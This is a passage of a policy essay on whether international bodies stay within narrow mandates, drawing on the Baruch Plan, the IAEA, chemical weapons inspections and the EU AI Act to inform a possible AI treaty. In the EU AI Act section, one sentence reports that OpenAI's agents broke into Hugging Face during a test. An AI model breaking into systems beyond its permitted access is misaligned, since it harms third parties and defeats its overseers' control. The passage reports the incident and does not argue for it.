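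Vladimír Clementis, speaking for Czechoslovakia, based his argument on this gap. He asked why states should give up a substantial part of their sovereignty when the plan's supporters would not commit to when or how the bombs would be eliminated. The question was fair, because states would start losing control immediately with no date set for the benefit.

### How much of the failure sovereignty explains

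That October the five other governments in the talks, including the United States and Britain, blamed the deadlock on sovereignty. They said they put world security first and would accept limits on their own freedom, while the Soviet Union put its sovereignty first. Zaidi and Dafoe are more critical of both sides, and call the failure "overdetermined", meaning it had more than enough causes. Mistrust had been growing since early 1945, and the two powers had conflicting interests around the world. By the middle of 1946 the American administration had given up on agreement and was negotiating for propaganda. The Soviet Union was doing the same, and also wanted to learn about the American bomb. Both countries kept working on their weapons during the talks.

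The Soviet documents now available fit this account. The University of Maryland's collection of them, *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy*, suggests that Stalin and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, followed the talks closely but may not have thought an agreement possible or even desirable. If they had already decided to have a bomb, no clause protecting internal affairs would have persuaded them to sign. Yet they did not reject every kind of international control. In November 1946 Molotov proposed to Stalin that the Soviet disarmament plan include a control body created through the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

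The Soviet bloc continued to oppose international ownership after the first Soviet test in August 1949, which is some evidence that sovereignty mattered separately from the American monopoly. The test had ended the monopoly, and Malik said that there was no longer any secret to protect. If the monopoly had been the only problem, the Soviet bloc might have softened its position. Instead Malik called the proposed agency a "super-monopoly" and Clementis called it a "super-trust". But the Cold War had also got much worse by then, so it is hard to tell how much of this opposition came from concern for sovereignty and how much from rivalry.

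The Americans were protective of their own sovereignty too. The consultants had warned that a total international monopoly would change American industrial practices for the worse, and Baruch went further than they did in sparing private companies. However, 48 governments supported the majority plan in 1949, which suggests that many states could accept losing control of one technology. This evidence is weak because most of them had no atomic industry to lose and all knew that the Soviet Union would block the plan.

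Sovereignty and rivalry were probably not separate causes. Gromyko said that the Soviet Union could not trust this majority with authority, not that it could never share authority. A state gives up control more easily to a body whose members wish it well or whose decisions it can block. The Soviet Union had neither assurance in 1947, and a sharper line between dangerous and safe activities would not have provided one.

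### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Zaidi and Dafoe chose the case because it resembles a future struggle over a technology like AI. Many people in 1945 saw atomic weapons as a threat to human existence, the science was moving fast, and an arms race was beginning. They conclude that a government may seriously adopt a radical scheme in such circumstances, though its support for the scheme can be "tenuous and cynical".

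They also list many differences, most of which make AI harder to control. Governments ran atomic research, whereas private companies lead in AI and will probably keep going whatever governments do. Atomic energy had little economic use in the 1940s, but AI is already used throughout the economy, and newcomers can enter the field more easily. The difference in economic use may matter most for a limited agreement, because the Atomic Development Authority would have taken over an industry that hardly anybody depended on yet.

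Compliance is also harder to check for AI. Other countries can detect a nuclear test from far away, and governments can control nuclear supplies without disrupting much other industry. More nuclear weapons add little strategic value once a country can retaliate after any attack. Zaidi and Dafoe see no such point for AI, so a country that agreed to stop might be giving up more.

Hiroshima had shown what an atomic bomb does. The dangers of AI are more theoretical, and governments may have to act without such a clear warning. AI accidents may also be harder to prevent, because an intelligent system can adapt to its surroundings, unlike a bomb or a power station.

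Some differences between 1946 and today could make agreement easier. The great powers of 1946 had incompatible economic systems and knew little about each other. Zaidi and Dafoe thought in 2021 that today's powers had more in common and more information. AI research is also more open than atomic research was, which might reduce suspicion but makes it harder to limit who has dangerous knowledge. These differences make the Soviet refusal in 1947 poor evidence about whether China or the United States would refuse a limited AI treaty.

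### Einstein's one further power

Some people outside government argued that no authority could control atomic energy without also controlling armies. Albert Einstein made this case in *Atomic War or Peace* (*Atlantic Monthly*, November 1945). He proposed that the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union found a world government and commit all their military strength to it. It would have authority over military matters and "only one further power", to intervene in countries where a minority was oppressing the majority. Einstein reasoned that such oppression creates the instability that leads to war. He named Spain and Argentina as examples, and wrote that the concept of non-intervention had to end.

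The second power follows from the purpose of the first. If the government exists to prevent war, and oppression leads to war, then preventing oppression is part of its job. But poverty, disputed borders and hostile newspapers have also helped cause wars. Einstein added only this one power, but his argument includes no reason why a later government would have to stop there.

Einstein's addition needed an exception for the Soviet Union. He acknowledged that a minority ruled there, but he did not think that conditions there in themselves threatened world peace, and he didn't want the founding of a world government to wait until all three powers were equally free. The new government could therefore intervene against the rulers of Spain but would leave Stalin alone. This may have been the only realistic way to include the Soviet Union, but it would also have let the strongest countries decide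 which oppression justified intervention.

In the autumn of 1947 Einstein addressed an open letter to the UN General Assembly, urging it to develop into a world government with directly elected delegates. If the Soviet Union refused to take part, he wrote, the other countries should go ahead without it but let it join later. Four leading Soviet scientists, including Sergei Vavilov, the president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, replied that November in the Moscow magazine *New Times*. They argued that a world state would be a cover for the supremacy of capitalist monopolies, and that countries that had fought for their independence needed sovereignty to protect it. A world government without the Soviet Union, they said, would serve American imperialism, whatever Einstein intended.

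Scientists in Stalin's Soviet Union could not safely have published anything very different, so the letter is better evidence of the official view than of their own. Its argument is still a serious one. Einstein's clause on oppression, from two years earlier, illustrates it better than his elected assembly does, because a dominant power might intervene in other countries for its own interest while claiming to act for their people.

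Einstein replied in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in early 1948. He thought Soviet suspicion was understandable after the invasions the country had suffered, but he called the idea that American capitalists controlled the General Assembly a kind of mythology. He argued that his critics opposed anarchy in economic life but defended it between states, where unlimited sovereignty left each country free to go to war. For Einstein, avoiding total destruction had to come before every other aim.

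That is a good reply to anyone who defends unlimited sovereignty, but a weaker one to someone who would accept a limited authority and wants to know who would control it. Einstein had admitted in 1945 that he feared the tyranny of a world government, though he feared another war more. He offered little that would reduce the danger of tyranny.

### Two draft constitutions

Grenville Clark, an American lawyer, and Louis Sohn, a Harvard law professor, tried to supply the missing rules. *World Peace Through World Law*, published in 1958, a year after governments had settled for the IAEA and its inspections, rewrote the UN Charter article by article. Every country would give up all its armed forces except the police it needed to keep order at home. To make this work, the UN would have inspectors, a standing force of several hundred thousand, courts that could settle disputes, and a limited revenue.

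Everything else would remain with the nations and their peoples. Clark and Sohn kept the list short partly because they expected resistance from people who feared interference in domestic affairs. A later model by Alesina and colleagues supports the same choice.

They also tried to answer the question Einstein had left open. No country would have a veto, and votes in the General Assembly would depend roughly on population. The four largest countries, China, India, the Soviet Union and the United States, would each have thirty representatives, and the smallest would have one. Neither superpower could have controlled such an assembly by itself. But each would have had to disarm completely and then trust a majority made up mostly of other countries. Gromyko had refused to trust such a majority even with atomic energy alone.

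The limits were also a little looser than they looked. The UN would have the powers that the Charter granted expressly or by clear implication, so lawyers could have continued the argument between Judge Hackworth and the majority in the 1949 *Reparation* case. The disarmament rules would apply even to countries that had not joined. Clark and Sohn added a World Development Authority to help poorer countries, because they thought extreme inequality between nations endangered peace. Like Einstein, they had moved from preventing war to treating one of its causes, but their version was milder because the new body would offer money rather than intervene by force.

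A committee at the University of Chicago had rejected the idea of a short list ten years earlier. Robert Hutchins, the university's head, chaired it, and the literary scholar Giuseppe Antonio Borgese was its secretary. Its *Preliminary Draft of a World Constitution* (1948) started from the belief that peace was impossible without justice. The draft gave a world government control of weapons, but also the power to tax, issue money, regulate some trade, approve immigration laws and settle border changes. The government could intervene in violence inside a country that affected world peace and justice. Earth, water, air and energy would be the common property of the human race.

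Like Clark and Sohn, the Chicago committee left nations every power it did not grant to the world government. But the powers it granted were so broad, including money, migration and the advancement of justice, that the clause reserving the rest would have protected very little.

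## Whether other international bodies stayed within narrow mandates

Governments never created Clark and Sohn's stronger UN or the Chicago committee's world government, so nobody can check whether either would have stayed within its powers. But since 1945 governments have created many bodies with one job each, and most have been running long enough to judge.

In *A Theory of International Organization*, Hooghe, Lenz and Marks (2019) followed 76 international organisations year by year from 1950 to 2010. They classified each one as general-purpose or task-specific by coding the wording of its founding documents with a lexicon. A general-purpose body has an open-ended aim, such as the EU's "ever closer union". A task-specific body works on a defined problem, such as whaling or shipping on the Rhine. To measure scope, they used eight legal, financial and organisational indicators to decide which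 of 25 policies each body handled in a given year.

| | General-purpose bodies | Task-specific bodies |
|---|---|---|
| Number in the data | 32 | 44 |
| Median number of members | 10 | 110 |
| New members per year | 0.31 | 1.30 |
| New policies per year | 0.185 | 0.022 |
| Policies added between founding and 2010 | 6.2 | About 1 |

At these rates, a general-purpose body takes on a new policy every five or six years, and a task-specific one about every 45 years.

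Hooghe and colleagues attribute the difference to how much the members have in common. States that share a religion, a political system or a legal tradition will sign a vague contract because they expect to interpret it similarly. States with little in common, such as the United States and China, prefer to define the problem in advance, so an AI treaty between those two would probably create a task-specific body. The UN is a major exception. It has an open-ended contract, even though the researchers' model put the chance of that at only about 13% because its membership is so mixed.

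Hooghe, Lenz and Marks (2019), in *Online appendix for “A Theory of International Organization”*, also tested having one dominant member as another possible explanation for growth in a body's scope, and found that it made no reliable difference. That is mildly reassuring about an AI body led by the United States, although a dominant member may care more about how a body uses its powers than about how many subjects it covers. Hooghe and Marks (2014) found that task-specific bodies tend to rely more on binding majority votes. States may be more willing to risk losing a vote when they know which subjects it can cover.

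These figures count the policies a body covers, not how far its powers extend within each one. An inspectorate that moved from visiting declared factories to searching private homes would not add a policy by this measure. A single new policy can also matter a great deal, since an AI body that added only press regulation would still be about average. Hooghe and colleagues also expect a task-specific body to broaden if its problem spreads into new areas, as AI is quickly doing.

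### Coal and steel

The European Coal and Steel Community is the best-known example of an international body that began with a narrow mandate. In 1951 France, West Germany, Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg agreed to put their coal and steel industries under a common High Authority. It could fine companies, forbid subsidies and, if the governments agreed, limit production. The six kept control of everything else. Fifty years later they shared a currency and had abolished passport checks at their common borders.

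In *The Uniting of Europe* (1958), the political scientist Ernst Haas described how common rules for coal and steel could lead to common rules elsewhere, because those industries are connected to the rest of the economy. Once steel could cross borders freely, differences in rail charges, taxes and wages distorted competition between steelmakers, so firms and trade unions that wanted the common market to work asked for common rules on those too. They began to lobby the High Authority as well as their own governments, and its officials encouraged them. Haas called this process spillover, a term economists use differently. MIRI's draft treaty already extends from training to chips and from chips to research for much the same reason.

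Critics of Haas, notably Andrew Moravcsik in *The Choice for Europe* (1998), objected that governments chose each large step themselves. The High Authority never acquired power over farming or general trade. The six governments negotiated the Treaties of Rome in 1957, their parliaments ratified them, and the treaties created two new communities beside the old one. Steps failed when governments didn't want them. The French parliament blocked a planned European army in 1954. In 1959, with unsold coal piling up, the High Authority asked for emergency powers to limit production, and the governments refused. Haas later called his theory obsolete. The Coal and Steel Community continued to deal with coal and steel until its treaty expired in 2002.

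This objection is strong, but it doesn't cover everything. In 1963 and 1964 the European Court of Justice ruled that Community law could give rights directly to individuals and that it overrode conflicting national law. The treaties didn't state the second rule, and several governments had argued against the first. The Treaty of Rome also contained a clause, now Article 352, that lets member governments give the Union a power missing from the treaties if the Union needs it to achieve the treaties' aims. The governments must agree unanimously, which limits the clause's use, but they don't need a new treaty.

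The Community was also never meant to stay narrow. Robert Schuman, the French foreign minister, presented the plan in 1950 as "a first step in the federation of Europe". Hooghe and colleagues recount that Winston Churchill, then leader of the opposition, was asked during the British debate on joining the talks whether he would give up any national sovereignty for a larger union. He was willing, "provided that we are satisfied with the conditions and the safeguards". Britain stayed out until 1973. Because the founders announced their wider aim, the case is poor evidence that narrow bodies grow beyond what their founders intended. It better supports the view that states should believe founders who announce a first step, as Baruch did in 1946.

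### Who decides what threatens the peace

The UN Charter lets the Security Council decide what counts as a "threat to the peace", and the Council has gained authority by interpreting that phrase more broadly, with almost no change to the Charter. In 1945 people mostly took the phrase to mean one country's army threatening another. In 1966 the Council applied it to Rhodesia's white minority government and imposed its first mandatory sanctions. In 1992 it found that the scale of human suffering in Somalia was enough to qualify as a threat, and in 1994 it authorised force to restore Haiti's elected president. In 2014 it called the Ebola epidemic in West Africa a threat to peace.

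Few people would want the Security Council to have ignored Somalia, but most of the Charter's drafters would have seen how a government came to power, or how a country copes with famine and disease, as an internal affair. Governments never amended the treaty to change that. Instead, all fifteen Council members, or at least nine with no veto, agreed to read two or three words in the Charter more broadly.

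The veto has limited the UN Security Council more than the text of the UN Charter has. In 2021 Russia vetoed a resolution that would have treated climate change as a security matter, although twelve of the fifteen members voted for it. The Council has never declared a permanent member's treatment of its own people a threat to peace. The veto in MIRI's draft would protect the United States and China in the same way.

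### What a majority could not vote itself

In 1993 the World Health Organization (WHO) tried to widen its remit by asking the International Court of Justice about the lawfulness of nuclear weapons. It failed because the decision rested with judges outside the organisation. By 11 votes to 3, the Court refused to answer because the question lay outside the WHO's functions. One argument for answering was that the WHO's assembly had passed the request by the required majority, so the Court should presume it valid. The Court replied that following the voting rules and staying within one's powers are separate questions, so a correct vote cannot give an organisation a power it lacks.

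The judges also asked whether the WHO's past practice had extended its mandate, because the way members apply a treaty over time can be evidence of what they agree it means. They found no such practice. Some members had opposed the request when the question of lawfulness first came up, and a WHO expert group had written in 1987 that outlining the political steps for preventing nuclear war was not its role. The case would have been harder if the WHO had passed resolutions on the subject for twenty years without members objecting. Members who want an AI body to stay narrow would therefore have to object the first time it oversteps, even if they like the result.

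The Court also quoted a 1927 ruling about a commission for the Danube, under which a body with a special purpose may exercise its functions "to their full extent" unless its treaty restricts them. A body limited to a few subjects can therefore still go very deep into each one, and with inspectors this is the more likely danger.

### Inspectors after Iraq

Nuclear inspection has expanded considerably since the 1960s but has stayed within the nuclear field. The IAEA's early safeguards covered particular plants and materials that a state had agreed to submit. The agency extended its 1965 rules, which the NPT Briefing Book's *Safeguards Agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026) reproduces, to plants that reprocess used fuel in 1966 and to plants that make new fuel in 1968. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 required members without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards on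 all their nuclear material.

In practice, inspectors mostly went to the sites a government had declared and checked that its figures added up. Iraq passed these checks in the 1980s while running a secret weapons programme, partly at a research centre the inspectors were visiting. The inspectors learned how large the programme was only after the 1991 Gulf War.

The IAEA sorted the proposed reforms into two groups rather than arguing that its duty to check all nuclear material implied a right to go anywhere. The first group contained measures that it thought existing agreements already allowed, such as taking environmental samples at places inspectors could already enter, and it began using these in 1995. Anything further needed new legal authority from each state. *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)* (Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and colleagues, 2010)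 dates the preparatory stage to 1991–1996. Governments then argued over the protocol's text in a committee of the agency's Board and adopted it in May 1997. Judge Hackworth had wanted a similar approach from the UN in 1949, when he said that members could sign an agreement if they wanted the organization to have a further power.

The result was the Additional Protocol. States that accept it make much more detailed declarations and give inspectors wider access, as INSS's *The IAEA Additional Protocol* explains. For instance, they report on the manufacture and export of sensitive technology, and inspectors can visit uranium mines and other places with no declared nuclear material, usually at a day's notice. Under the protocol, inspectors entered factories and laboratories that the agency had never entered before, but only to look for nuclear activity.

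Adopting an IAEA additional protocol is voluntary. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, 138 states had one in force by December 2021, some because other countries required it in return for nuclear cooperation. Other states have been able to resist this pressure. Brazil has no protocol and, according to Hiroshima for Peace, opposes making it the standard for everyone. Algeria signed one in 2018 but had not brought it into force by the end of 2024, according to the IAEA's *Conclusion of Additional Protocols*.

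The need for consent also slows fairly small corrections to the rules. States with very little nuclear material used to sign a short text that suspended most inspection. In 2005 the Board decided that this text was a weakness and approved a stricter one, but it couldn't impose the new version on states that already had the old one. Fifteen states still had the old text after the 2024 changes, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*. The agency could only stop drawing conclusions about whether those states were complying, and offer to help them change. Iran, which had signed the Additional Protocol but never ratified it, stopped applying it in February 2021, and inspectors lost much of their ability to monitor its centrifuge production.

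The strongest states have also accepted less oversight. NTI (2021) notes that the five recognised nuclear powers and India have IAEA additional protocols that differ a lot from the model, and the United States doesn't have to accept full safeguards. Its protocol lets it exclude activities of direct national security significance. An AI treaty could not copy these exemptions, because the states with the most bargaining power would be the ones training the most dangerous systems.

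### Managed access

Chemical inspectors face a problem closer to the one AI inspectors would face. Any large chemical plant might be able to make a weapon, and most are ordinary businesses with trade secrets. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, deals with this through managed access, a set of rules that lets plants protect confidential information while showing inspectors enough to check compliance.

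Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a member that suspects another of making nerve gas at a pesticide plant can demand a challenge inspection, which the accused state has no right to refuse. But the accused state may cover sensitive equipment, log off computers and remove private papers. It may limit chemical tests to whether a banned substance is present, and it may let inspectors enter only some of the rooms, which they pick at random. If it keeps them out of a room, it must make every reasonable effort to prove in some other way that nothing illegal is inside. The Executive Council of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons can also stop the inspection within twelve hours if three quarters of its members find the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty.

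Something similar could work in a data centre, where inspectors need to know how much computing a cluster has done but not what a hospital or army used it for. An accused government could show them sealed meters and a random sample of machines and keep the rest covered. The rule about alternative proof would be the hardest part to apply, because the best tools for proving what a chip has done are still at the research stage.

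Nobody knows how well managed access works against a government that is hiding something, because no member demanded a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years. US law also lets the president refuse an inspection that might threaten national security, and the Senate insisted that no samples leave the country for analysis. The convention has respected its members' internal affairs partly because they have not used challenge inspections, its most intrusive power.

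### A chemical weapons law and a burned thumb

A state's own government can also stretch a treaty through the law that implements it. American prosecutors did this in the case of Carol Anne Bond, a Pennsylvania microbiologist whose appeal led to the US Supreme Court's decision in *Bond v. United States* (2014). Rietiker (2014) notes in *Chemical Weapons before the US Supreme Court* that the court rarely deals with arms control.

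In 2006 Bond's closest friend, Myrlinda Haynes, announced that she was pregnant, and Bond discovered that her own husband was the father. Bond stole an arsenic compound from her employer, a chemical manufacturer, and bought another toxic chemical, potassium dichromate, on Amazon. Over the next several months she went to Haynes's home at least 24 times and spread the chemicals on her car door, mailbox and doorknob. Both chemicals can kill in high doses, but Bond hoped to give Haynes a rash. The chemicals were easy to see, and Haynes avoided them every time but one, when she burned her thumb slightly and rinsed it with water.

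Haynes called the local police repeatedly, and they eventually told her to try the post office. Postal inspectors set up cameras, which filmed Bond stealing an envelope from the mailbox and stuffing potassium dichromate into the muffler of Haynes's car. Federal prosecutors charged Bond with stealing mail and with using a chemical weapon in violation of the 1998 act implementing the convention. She pleaded guilty but kept her right to appeal, and a judge sentenced her to six years in prison.

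The act defines a chemical weapon much as the convention does, as any chemical that can cause death, temporary incapacitation or permanent harm to people or animals, unless its owner has a peaceful purpose. Bond's chemicals fitted that definition. Chief Justice John Roberts pointed out that a few drops of vinegar would also fit it if a parent was thinking of using them to poison the children's goldfish.

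All nine justices voted to overturn the conviction, and five others joined Roberts's opinion. In the American system, states handle local crime, and Pennsylvania had several laws that covered what Bond did. Roberts reasoned that if Congress had wanted to turn local assaults into federal chemical weapons cases, it would have said so clearly. The broad definition alone wasn't clear enough, so he read "chemical weapon" in its ordinary sense. He also doubted that the governments that wrote the convention, with war and terrorism in mind, cared about such a crime. The convention requires each country to carry it out "in accordance with its constitutional processes", which left room for Pennsylvania to prosecute Bond itself.

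Justice Antonin Scalia agreed with the result but thought that Roberts had rewritten a perfectly clear law. He read the act as covering Bond, so the question for him was whether Congress had the power to pass it. The obstacle to limiting that power was *Missouri v. Holland* (1920), a case about migratory birds in which, the New York Times reported, Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote that if a treaty is valid, so is the law that carries it out. Scalia warned that this left Congress "only one treaty away from acquiring a general police power". He imagined an international convention against polygamy that would let Congress rewrite each state's inheritance law.

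According to the Congressional Research Service's *Bond v. United States*, three justices would have held that the treaty power did not allow the federal government to punish Bond. The other six avoided the question, so Holmes's rule still stands. Congress could try to cover cases like Bond's by writing a clearer act.

The limit held in this case, but it constrained the US government, not the convention's inspectors, who had played no part. It also depended on independent judges and a federal constitution, neither of which a Chinese or Saudi defendant could count on.

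The definition caused much of the trouble. Someone with a home computer could not easily break a law against training AI above 10²⁴ FLOP, but MIRI's wording, which bans anything that would "materially advance toward" superintelligence, might cover a student's coursework. A treaty could require members to prosecute only people who exceed a published compute threshold, and leave everything else to their ordinary criminal law.

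### Powers taken in emergencies

Limits that normally hold may give way in a crisis. The political scientist Christian Kreuder-Sonnen studied what happens afterwards in a 2019 book, summarised in *International Organizations’ Emergency Powers*, published by E-International Relations. The study examines six cases at the Security Council, the WHO and the EU in which an international body claimed more discretion than its rules normally allowed. In some cases the body kept the new power, which Kreuder-Sonnen calls a ratchet, while in others opponents forced at least a partial rollback.

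| Body and crisis | New power | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| Security Council, after the attacks of 11 September 2001 | Permanent laws binding every state | Kept, and used again in other fields |
| Security Council, after the same attacks | Sanctions on named terror suspects, who could not appeal to a court | Partly rolled back |
| WHO, during the SARS outbreak | Emergency measures beyond its existing rules | Members made many of them permanent |
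| WHO, during the swine flu pandemic | Emergency measures after it declared a pandemic | Members restricted its authority |

The two Security Council cases make the best comparison because the Council took both powers in the same crisis. In a review of the book, *Christian Kreuder-Sonnen. 2019. Emergency Powers of International Organizations*, Vabulas (2020) describes the first power as rule by decree, in place of a tradition based on states' consent. The United States and most of the other permanent members wanted to keep both powers, so their influence cannot explain why one lasted and the other didn't.

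Kreuder-Sonnen argues that a power survives when its defenders can persuade others that it is proportionate. This is easier when the crisis still seems serious and the measures appear to work without hurting individuals too badly. In 2004 the UN Security Council extended its lawmaking to keep weapons of mass destruction away from terrorists. Some states protested that the Charter gave it no such role, but they found little support elsewhere, and the Council's defenders dismissed their concerns as "legal niceties".

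The sanctions lists, by contrast, froze the money of particular people who had no way to clear their names. A few campaign groups objected first, then a group of states, many lawyers and finally the European Court of Justice, which in 2008 struck down the EU rules that applied the sanctions to Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman. Fear of terrorism had also faded by then. The Security Council gave way in stages and appointed an ombudsperson to review requests for removal from the list.

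In the Council's two cases, complaints about sovereignty failed and complaints about individual rights succeeded, which is discouraging for a limit meant to protect states. An AI body that took emergency control of data centres might well keep it, while one that put named researchers under surveillance would meet more resistance. But six cases are few, and it is hard to measure how persuasive an argument was without looking at who won.

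Hanrieder and Kreuder-Sonnen, in *Securitization and emergency governance in global health*, warn that emergency powers can make it easier to treat the next problem as an emergency too. They discuss institutional ways to contain this. MIRI's draft includes one such safeguard, a thirty-day limit on emergency changes, but the United States and China alone could extend those changes. The safeguard would be much stronger if extensions also required a vote of the other members.

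### Which limits held

All this evidence comes from bodies that governments were willing to create, and governments tend to avoid creating bodies they expect to lose control of. The Atomic Development Authority, proposed in 1946, would have been the most useful comparison for an AI monopoly, but it was never created. States also write narrow mandates for problems they can separate from the rest of politics and vague ones where they hope the body's role will grow, so the wording may reflect their intentions more than it restrains anyone. Hooghe and colleagues accept that states design the contract and the scope together, and that neither simply causes the other.

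Most of these bodies were also weak. *The International Authority Database* describes states as still largely in control of most international organisations, whose monitoring and enforcement powers are relatively undeveloped. A body that can barely enforce its own rules has few chances to exceed them. None of the bodies described here had a technology that would have let it ignore its members. Hooghe and colleagues describe the whole period they study as a single case, the liberal order after 1945, with American dominance and no world war. A treaty between the United States and China could not rely on those conditions.

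Within these limits, the bodies differed most consistently in who had to agree to an expansion of their powers. The IAEA could use the Additional Protocol only in states that had signed it, and the European governments had to ratify new treaties before they pooled anything beyond coal and steel. The Security Council needed only its own members' votes. The WHO falls in between, since its member states decided after each epidemic whether to let it keep its new powers.

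Outside judges also helped enforce limits, stopping the WHO in 1996, the American prosecutors in Bond's case and, indirectly, the Security Council's sanctions lists. Each time, someone had to be willing and able to go to court, and the losing side had to accept the ruling. An inspectorate that depended on its members for staff, money and access would probably accept a ruling against it, but a joint project with a monopoly on the most capable AI might not have to.

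Requiring every state's consent is the best-supported safeguard, but AI may advance too quickly for states to approve every change to a compute limit. The IAEA took about six years after the discoveries in Iraq to produce a model protocol, and many more to persuade most states to sign it. Better algorithms could make a fixed compute limit useless within six years. States could instead agree in advance on a formula for lowering the limit, with a floor, and require fresh consent for any new subject, any new kind of inspection and any limit below the floor.

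## How governments now divide power over frontier AI

The European Union's AI Act, a 2024 law that takes effect in stages, is the nearest working example of bounded sovereignty over AI. The EU's 27 members have given one institution sole authority over the makers of general-purpose AI models, but they enforce most of the other rules themselves and kept national security out of the law.

### What Brussels supervises

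The EU AI Act gives the European Commission, the EU's executive, "exclusive powers to supervise and enforce" its chapter on general-purpose models, and requires the Commission to entrust this work to its AI Office (text reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 88 Enforcement of the Obligations of Providers of General-Purpose AI Models*). A national regulator that suspects a model's maker of breaking these rules can ask the Commission to act but can't act itself.

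Every company that offers such a model in the EU must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Makers of models with systemic risk must also take measures against dangers such as cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of human control, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026). The Act allows companies to train models above this threshold, which is ten times the level at which MIRI's draft would ban training.

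The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if it finds the model just as capable, and a company whose model is above the threshold can argue that it poses no such risk. As algorithms and chips improve, the Commission can change the threshold unless the European Parliament or a qualified majority of governments objects within a few months. Estonia couldn't block a change alone, but it would have a vote, which it wouldn't have under MIRI's draft. This procedure is also much quicker than asking 27 parliaments to ratify a new threshold.

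The companies' duties began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission couldn't enforce them for the first year. According to *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026), the Commission gained the power on 2 August 2026 to demand documents, evaluate a model with access to the source code, and order a company to take the model off the EU market. It can also fine companies up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover, which for Google's parent company, Alphabet, would exceed €9 billion. Companies have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance, according to the explanatory site artificialintelligenceact.eu.

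These powers reach well beyond Europe. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the law, shows that the law covers anyone who places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever they are located. The United States never agreed to let Brussels supervise OpenAI or Anthropic. The companies accept supervision because they want European customers, and they can avoid it by staying out of the EU market. McBride and Thierer (2025), in *The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties*, note that numerous AI companies have refused to release models to Europeans. Keeping a model out of Europe would spare Europeans a bad product, but it wouldn't protect them from a pathogen somebody designed with that model elsewhere.

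### What the members kept

National regulators enforce most of the rules on using AI, such as those for employers who screen job applicants with it. Many were not ready to do this. By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight EU member states had told the Commission which office would serve as their contact point (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*).

Article 2(3) of the AI Act preserves member states' powers over national security and excludes AI systems that serve only military, defence or national security purposes. France could build a frontier model only for its army, and the AI Office would have no right to ask about it. This exclusion is reasonable in a product safety law, but a treaty against dangerous training runs would have to cover these systems too.

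The Act also mostly exempts AI that a company is still developing or testing. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test in July 2026. According to 高, Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post. The EU has pooled control over a product that companies sell, but that control largely excludes training and military use, which most worry the people who write AI treaties.

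### How the line moved in 2026

In July 2026, less than two years after the AI Act entered into force, the EU widened the AI Office's role through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*. The Office already had powers over AI systems whose maker had also built the underlying model. The regulation made it the only supervisor of those systems, with some exceptions. It also extended the Office's role to systems whose maker belongs to the same corporate group as the model's maker, and to AI in very large online platforms and search engines.

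Suppose OpenAI sells schools exam-marking software that runs on its own model. The AI Office alone will check whether OpenAI follows the rules. A French regulator with good reason to suspect a breach can ask the Office to investigate, and the Office has four months to say whether it will. The schools will still answer to the French regulator. If a start-up in Lyon built the same software on OpenAI's model, the French regulator would supervise the start-up too. This division is easy to apply because it depends on who owns the companies, but ownership has little to do with how dangerous the software is.

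Governments kept authority over AI in some of their most sensitive areas. National regulators still supervise AI in critical infrastructure, the courts and regulated products such as medical devices, along with certain systems that police forces, border agencies and banks provide. These exceptions don't cover AI used in schools or hiring, or software meant to influence voters. The original Act puts that software in the same category as AI for the courts, but of the two, the amendment leaves only AI for the courts to national regulators.

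For the systems it supervises, the AI Office can now send staff into a company's premises in the EU to copy records, question employees and seal rooms. If the company resists, national authorities must help, with police if necessary. Where national law requires a warrant, a judge checks that any use of force is neither arbitrary nor excessive. The judge may not demand the Office's file or question whether the inspection is necessary, and only the EU's Court of Justice can rule on whether the Office's decision was lawful.

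National judges have given up much of their authority here. But a national regulator must assist when an investigation involves a public authority's data or AI, and the Office may use what it collects only to enforce this law. Because the Court can overrule the Office, the Office interferes with companies but does not dominate them in Pettit's sense.

The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) records a vote of 423 to 57 for the changes, with 174 abstentions. Only a qualified majority of member governments had to agree, so none had a veto, and no treaty had to be amended, because the law relies on the EU's general power to harmonise rules for its single market. The Parliament's Members' Research Service (2026) had described the proposal as "further centralisation".

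As with the Security Council, the Office's authority grew without the consent of every state, but the growth was public and fairly modest, and elected politicians voted on it. The same law postponed the rules for high-risk AI, including exam-marking software, to December 2027 or later.

For now, EU enforcement of the AI Act looks more likely to be too weak than to overreach. The evaluation unit had 36 people when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Christoph cites a report recommending at least 160 staff for this work by 2030.

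The EU shows that states can hand over one part of AI policy, keep the rest and let a court enforce the division. It is weaker evidence that rival states could do the same, because EU members already shared a court, a parliament and a body of law, and most had no frontier developer whose freedom they were giving up.

### A treaty that leaves out defence

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened its own AI convention for signature in September 2024. The Biden administration signed it for the United States. The convention's central duty, as quoted by McBride and Thierer, is to "adopt or maintain appropriate legislative, administrative or other measures". Each state chooses the measures, and there are no international inspectors.

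Article 3 of the convention lets states exempt activities that protect their national security, though these must still respect international law. The convention does not cover national defence, and it generally does not cover research on AI systems that are not yet available for use. For private companies, a state can apply the convention's obligations directly or address the risks in another way.

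The convention covers how a welfare office or a court treats people when it uses AI, which is mostly an internal matter. It leaves each state free to train any AI it likes and give it to the army. This is close to the reverse of bounded sovereignty, which would put only frontier AI under collective control. Governments evidently find it easier to accept common principles for their welfare offices than any limit on their weapons, so a treaty limited to frontier AI would start with the hardest subject.

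### Control without pooling

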